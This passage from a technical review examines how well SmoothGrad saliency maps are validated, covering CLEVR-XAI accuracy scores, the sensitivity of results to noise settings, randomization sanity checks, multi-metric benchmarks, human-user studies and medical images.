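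The difference between the two methods was smaller on harder questions, which can involve several objects. For the objects that a question singles out, SmoothGrad had a mass accuracy of 0.49 and a rank accuracy of 0.33, compared with 0.45 and 0.28 for the gradient.

### Sharper maps and better rankings

Mass accuracy can rise without any improvement in the ranking. Suppose every pixel on an average-sized target has the value 3 and every other pixel has the value 1. The ranking is perfect, but the mass accuracy is only 0.07 because the background is much larger than the target. Squaring the values raises the mass accuracy to 0.19, and taking their fourth power raises it to 0.68.

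This affects the table because the SmoothGrad version with the best mass accuracy averaged squared gradients, and Arras and colleagues squared those averages again when they combined the colour channels. Its values therefore grow with the fourth power of the gradient. They treated the plain gradient the same way, so comparing it with this version of SmoothGrad is fair. But they squared the values of layer-wise relevance propagation and Integrated Gradients only once, so rank accuracy is the safer score for comparing SmoothGrad with other methods.

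In CLEVR-XAI, the SmoothGrad version with the best rank accuracy averaged gradients without squaring them, whereas in ROAR the squared version beat the signed one by as much as 75 percentage points. Differences between the tests probably explain much of this conflict. In CLEVR-XAI, a large negative average counts as much as a large positive one, because the researchers took the largest absolute value over the colour channels. CLEVR-XAI also has no second network that could predict the class from the pattern of deleted pixels. SmoothGrad's rank accuracy of 0.49 is far above chance, so its poor ROAR scores don't mean that its rankings are generally uninformative.

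### How much the settings mattered

Arras and colleagues tried noise levels of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 as fractions of the image's range, with 20, 50, 100 or 300 copies. They tested each combination with and without squaring, and with and without multiplying by the image, making 80 versions of SmoothGrad. A noise level of 0.05 with 300 copies was best for both scores. Since 300 was the largest number they tried, more copies might have helped further.

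SmoothGrad did much worse with the settings that Smilkov and colleagues had suggested. With at most 100 copies and a noise level of at least 0.10, its mass accuracy would have fallen by at least 0.10, to at most 0.50, practically the same as the gradient's 0.49. Its rank accuracy would have fallen by at least 0.08, to at most 0.41, compared with the gradient's 0.34. The published results vary both settings together, so they don't show whether the extra noise or the smaller number of copies lowered accuracy more.

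Chance doesn't explain the winning setting's lead, since the standard error of the mean mass accuracy over about 39,000 questions is only about 0.002. But the researchers could compare 80 versions with the known answer, which someone explaining a network's decision on a new photograph can't do. A noise level that suits clean renderings on a grey surface also may not suit photographs. The table shows what SmoothGrad can achieve with well-chosen settings, and a user who relies on the usual advice should expect worse results.

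### Whether the network uses the known answer

CLEVR-XAI measures agreement with the image regions its designers expect the network to use. It also tests faithfulness if the network does use those regions. For most photographs, nobody knows whether a network uses the regions people expect. CLEVR-XAI's plain background removes most clues from an object's surroundings, but the objects' shadows, which the masks leave out, could still help with questions about shape.

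As a check, Arras and colleagues looked separately at questions about colour, which a network can answer only from the object itself. The best methods' scores barely changed. SmoothGrad's mass accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.55, and its rank accuracy stayed at 0.49.

When asked for the colour of a yellow rubber ball, the network wrongly answered "brown", apparently because it had used a brown cylinder nearby. Every method's map had a mass accuracy of 0.0 on the ball. A faithful map should miss the ball in this case, so the researchers excluded wrong answers, but a network can also reach a right answer without using the object it was expected to use.

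In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to tell apart two images, each with one object in the centre and another near the edge. The network classified both images correctly, and still did so when only the edge objects were present, but it performed at chance with only the central ones. A map that highlighted both objects would therefore misdescribe the network, even though the designers intended the network to use both.

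Two training images are an extreme case, and a network that has to answer questions about thousands of scenes can less easily ignore the target. The objection still applies to parts of an object. If the network can determine the colour of a ball from a quarter of its surface, a faithful map may highlight only that quarter. Mass accuracy doesn't penalize such a map, but rank accuracy does.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by setting the network's weights by hand. One of their networks counts the pixels of certain exact colours, so every pixel of a counted colour matters equally. They did not test SmoothGrad on it, but the result follows from the design. For a colour value $x$ between 0 and 255 and a target value $N$, the detector computes

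$$I_N(x) = \max(0,\; 1-|x-N|),$$

and the pixel counts as a match according to

$$C(r,g,b) = \max\big(0,\; I_R(r)+I_G(g)+I_B(b)-2\big).$$

Changing any of a pixel's three colour values by one brightness step switches the detector off. The detector's response is symmetric around the target colour, so the slopes on either side cancel. In the version of the network that ignores unfamiliar colours, the exact SmoothGrad value of a counted pixel is therefore 0 at every noise level. At 10 percent noise, only about one noisy copy in 200,000 activates the detector, so a map from 50 copies would be almost blank.

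The plain gradient would mark exactly the right pixels, but only because of a software convention. The target colour lies on a kink, and common programs set the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0, which here gives a slope of 1 for every matching value. The example repeats the camera mark from an earlier section at every pixel and is just as artificial.

### Replacing the learned weights

The model-randomization test of Adebayo and colleagues compares a network's map with the map from the same architecture after random numbers have replaced its weights, so it doesn't require knowing the right answer. The researchers randomized all the layers at once, one layer at a time, and in a cascade from the output down to the input. If the map hardly changes, it can't help anyone find out what the network has learned. The test measures whether a map depends on the model, which is only one part of faithfulness.

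A second version randomizes the labels of the training images. The network memorizes the shuffled labels with more than 95 percent accuracy, but does no better than guessing on new images. If its maps match those of a properly trained network, they can't depend on the relationship between images and labels. The maps from the plain gradient and SmoothGrad both changed substantially when tested on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing.

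Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, included noise averaging in the weight test. They randomized an Inception network layer by layer and computed eight kinds of map, including noise-averaged Integrated Gradients. When they left out the usual multiplication by the difference between the image and the baseline, the maps from all the methods that use ordinary gradients, including the noise-averaged one, changed in response to the randomization.

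With the multiplication, Integrated Gradients maps kept the outline of the image. For a digit on a black background with a black baseline, this happens because the multiplier is 0 for every background pixel, so the maps of any two networks agree there whatever their weights are. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that the multiplier mattered much less for a language model that classified film reviews. They added up the values within each token's embedding, where positive and negative values tend to cancel. They recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplier, which is also sensible for SmoothGrad programs that offer the multiplier.

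Two SmoothGrad maps of the same trained network differ because of Monte Carlo error, so randomization tests of SmoothGrad need a control that tests of the plain gradient don't. In the earlier example with 50 copies, the expected correlation between two such maps was only 0.33. If the maps of a trained and a random network have a correlation of 0.05, one should compare it with 0.33 rather than 1. Otherwise, a map made from too few copies could pass the test just because it is noisy. Using the same noise for both networks doesn't solve this, because their gradients respond to the noise differently.

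### Why passing is not enough

An explanation of what a network has learned must be sensitive to the network's weights, but this sensitivity is far from sufficient, because it is easy to design a useless method that passes a test for it. For example, a program could use the weights to seed a random number generator and display the resulting numbers as a map. Any change to the weights would produce a completely different map, but the map would explain nothing.

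A map that passes can also look convincing for a network that has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues applied several methods, including SmoothGrad, to a network with one random convolutional filter and found that the maps can resemble the output of an edge detector. A one-dimensional version shows why. Take a row of pixels and the score

$$S(x) = \sum_j \max(0,\; x_{j+1}-x_j).$$

This score adds up all the increases in brightness along the row and has nothing to do with any class. By the formula for one hidden layer, the exact SmoothGrad value of pixel $j$ is

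$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{x_j-x_{j-1}}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{x_{j+1}-x_j}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right).$$

Where neighbouring pixels are equal, both terms are one half and the value is 0. If the brightness jumps by 0.5 and $\sigma = 0.15$, the pixels on either side of the jump have values of −0.49 and +0.49. The SmoothGrad map of this function is therefore a clean outline of the image. The map is faithful to the function, and it also passes the weight test, because a different filter would give a different map. But someone who saw the outline of a gazelle might well conclude that the network had learned to recognise gazelles.

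Guided Backprop failed both randomization tests on image classifiers but beat SmoothGrad by rank in CLEVR-XAI. Arras and colleagues take this conflict as a reason to distrust randomization tests, which they consider too far removed from the prediction a map is supposed to explain.

The two results are compatible, though. On average, 58 percent of the brightness in Guided Backprop's maps fell on the target and 72 percent fell on objects in general. The target therefore received about four fifths of the brightness on objects, although it makes up only about a sixth of their total area. An untrained network can't connect the word "cyan" with cyan pixels, so these maps must depend on what the network learned. The failure on ordinary classifiers doesn't necessarily carry over to a network that has to select an object. A good CLEVR-XAI score also doesn't show that Guided Backprop is sensitive to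 the weights of an image classifier, where one object often fills the picture and a map that shows only edges can look right.

### Many metrics at once

In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) compared 17 explanation methods using 20 metrics on photographs, satellite images, medical scans and three-dimensional data. Eleven metrics measure faithfulness, mostly by changing the input and recording the model's response. Six measure robustness, or stability under small changes, and three measure complexity, which is meant to capture how concise and understandable a map is.

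The researchers left noise-averaged maps out of the main comparison because they concluded from a separate test that averaging made little difference. In that test, they applied SmoothGrad and VarGrad to the five best-ranked methods on images, including Integrated Gradients and gradient times input.

| Criterion | Effect of noise averaging |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | No substantial improvement from SmoothGrad or VarGrad |
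| Robustness | No substantial improvement from SmoothGrad or VarGrad |
| Complexity | SmoothGrad substantially improved three of the five methods |

Klein and colleagues contrast this with the large gains that Hooker and colleagues found for SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad. But the test by Klein and colleagues doesn't cover the original SmoothGrad, because the plain gradient isn't one of their five base methods. Some of the five already average gradients. Expected Gradients, for example, averages over many baselines as well as points on the path, so there is less left to smooth by averaging over noisy copies.

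SmoothGrad's better complexity scores give little support to the claim that its maps are easier to read. A better score means that fewer pixels hold most of the map's total, which is poor evidence that those pixels form a coherent shape. Klein and colleagues assume that averaging made the maps more localised, but they also point out that all three complexity metrics treat pixels independently and ignore their positions. Shuffling a map's pixels into static would not change its score. The metrics also rated Grad-CAM's maps as complex, although these usually show one or two smooth blobs.

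SmoothGrad doesn't always make maps sparser. In the main test by Bykov and colleagues, it made the plain gradient's maps less sparse. The effect seems to depend on the base method and the images.

The lack of improvement in robustness is more surprising, because there is a mathematical limit on how fast an exact SmoothGrad map can change, and several earlier experiments found large gains. The choice of base methods and the way the researchers summarised the results may each explain part of it. They avoided raw scores in their main rankings because these can be extremely skewed, but they reported mean scores for the test of noise averaging, and a few extreme values can hide a change in the mean. Elsewhere in the same paper, varying the amount of noise in Expected Gradients did significantly improve robustness. The table is therefore weaker evidence against stability under noise averaging than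 it appears.

The faithfulness result is also hard to interpret because the metrics often disagree with each other. For gradient times input, only about 27 percent of cases showed significantly more agreement than random rankings would. ROAD, which fills in deleted pixels from their neighbours, was negatively correlated with several metrics that remove pixels one after another. If averaging helped by one definition of faithfulness and hurt by another, the mean over eleven metrics would barely change.

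Some of these metrics can also be unreliable on inputs unlike the training data, as Zhang and colleagues showed with their hand-built network. They ranked eight methods by how well they matched the known answer, and then by Insertion, a metric that adds pixels to a blank image in order of importance and tracks the score. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.02 when the network behaved unpredictably on unfamiliar colours and 0.42 when it ignored them. For Deletion, which removes pixels, the correlations were 0.47 and 0.61. Klein and colleagues use both metrics. Their finding is good evidence against a large, general gain in faithfulness from noise averaging, but it can't rule out a gain for one network and one kind of change.

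### Human users

Meeting these standards is neither necessary nor sufficient for a map to be useful, so testing usefulness requires giving people a task. In the picture-or-caption study by Yeh and colleagues, people using SmoothGrad maps gave 16 right answers out of 32, one more than with the raw gradient.

Guessing between two answers would be right half of the time, so there was no sign that either the gradient or SmoothGrad helped. But the sample is too small to rule out a moderate benefit. With 16 right answers out of 32, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 32 to 68 percent. Reliably detecting an improvement from 50 to 60 percent would take nearly 400 answers for each method. Only the map designed to minimise infidelity did well enough to stand out in such a small study.

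*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* includes an experiment in which people tried to identify defective models. They failed to do so from the maps and relied mainly on the models' predictions. A study that shows people both a map and a prediction therefore needs a comparison group that sees only the prediction, to separate the map's effect from the prediction's.

### Medical images

Maps of medical images are especially hard to judge by eye, because a plausible outline of the anatomy can look like a reason for the diagnosis. Adebayo and colleagues tested a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays, and found that its Guided Backprop map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a network with random weights. They did not print the SmoothGrad map for this case. SmoothGrad maps changed when networks were trained on shuffled labels for digits and clothing, which suggests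 that the map would change here too. Such a change wouldn't show that the map marks the parts of the bone that determine the estimate.

Klein and colleagues included retinal scans among their images and found that the methods' rankings differed only slightly between datasets. None of their criteria checks whether a map marks diseased tissue. One could test this with CLEVR-XAI's two scores, using a doctor's outline of the disease as the target, but the network might use clues elsewhere in the scan, which CLEVR-XAI's plain backgrounds rule out. Suppose a network detects collapsed lungs from the chest tube used to treat them. A map that highlights the tube would be faithful to the network but score close to zero against an outline of the collapsed area. That low score would be a valuable warning about the network, as long as nobody mistook it for a fault in the map.
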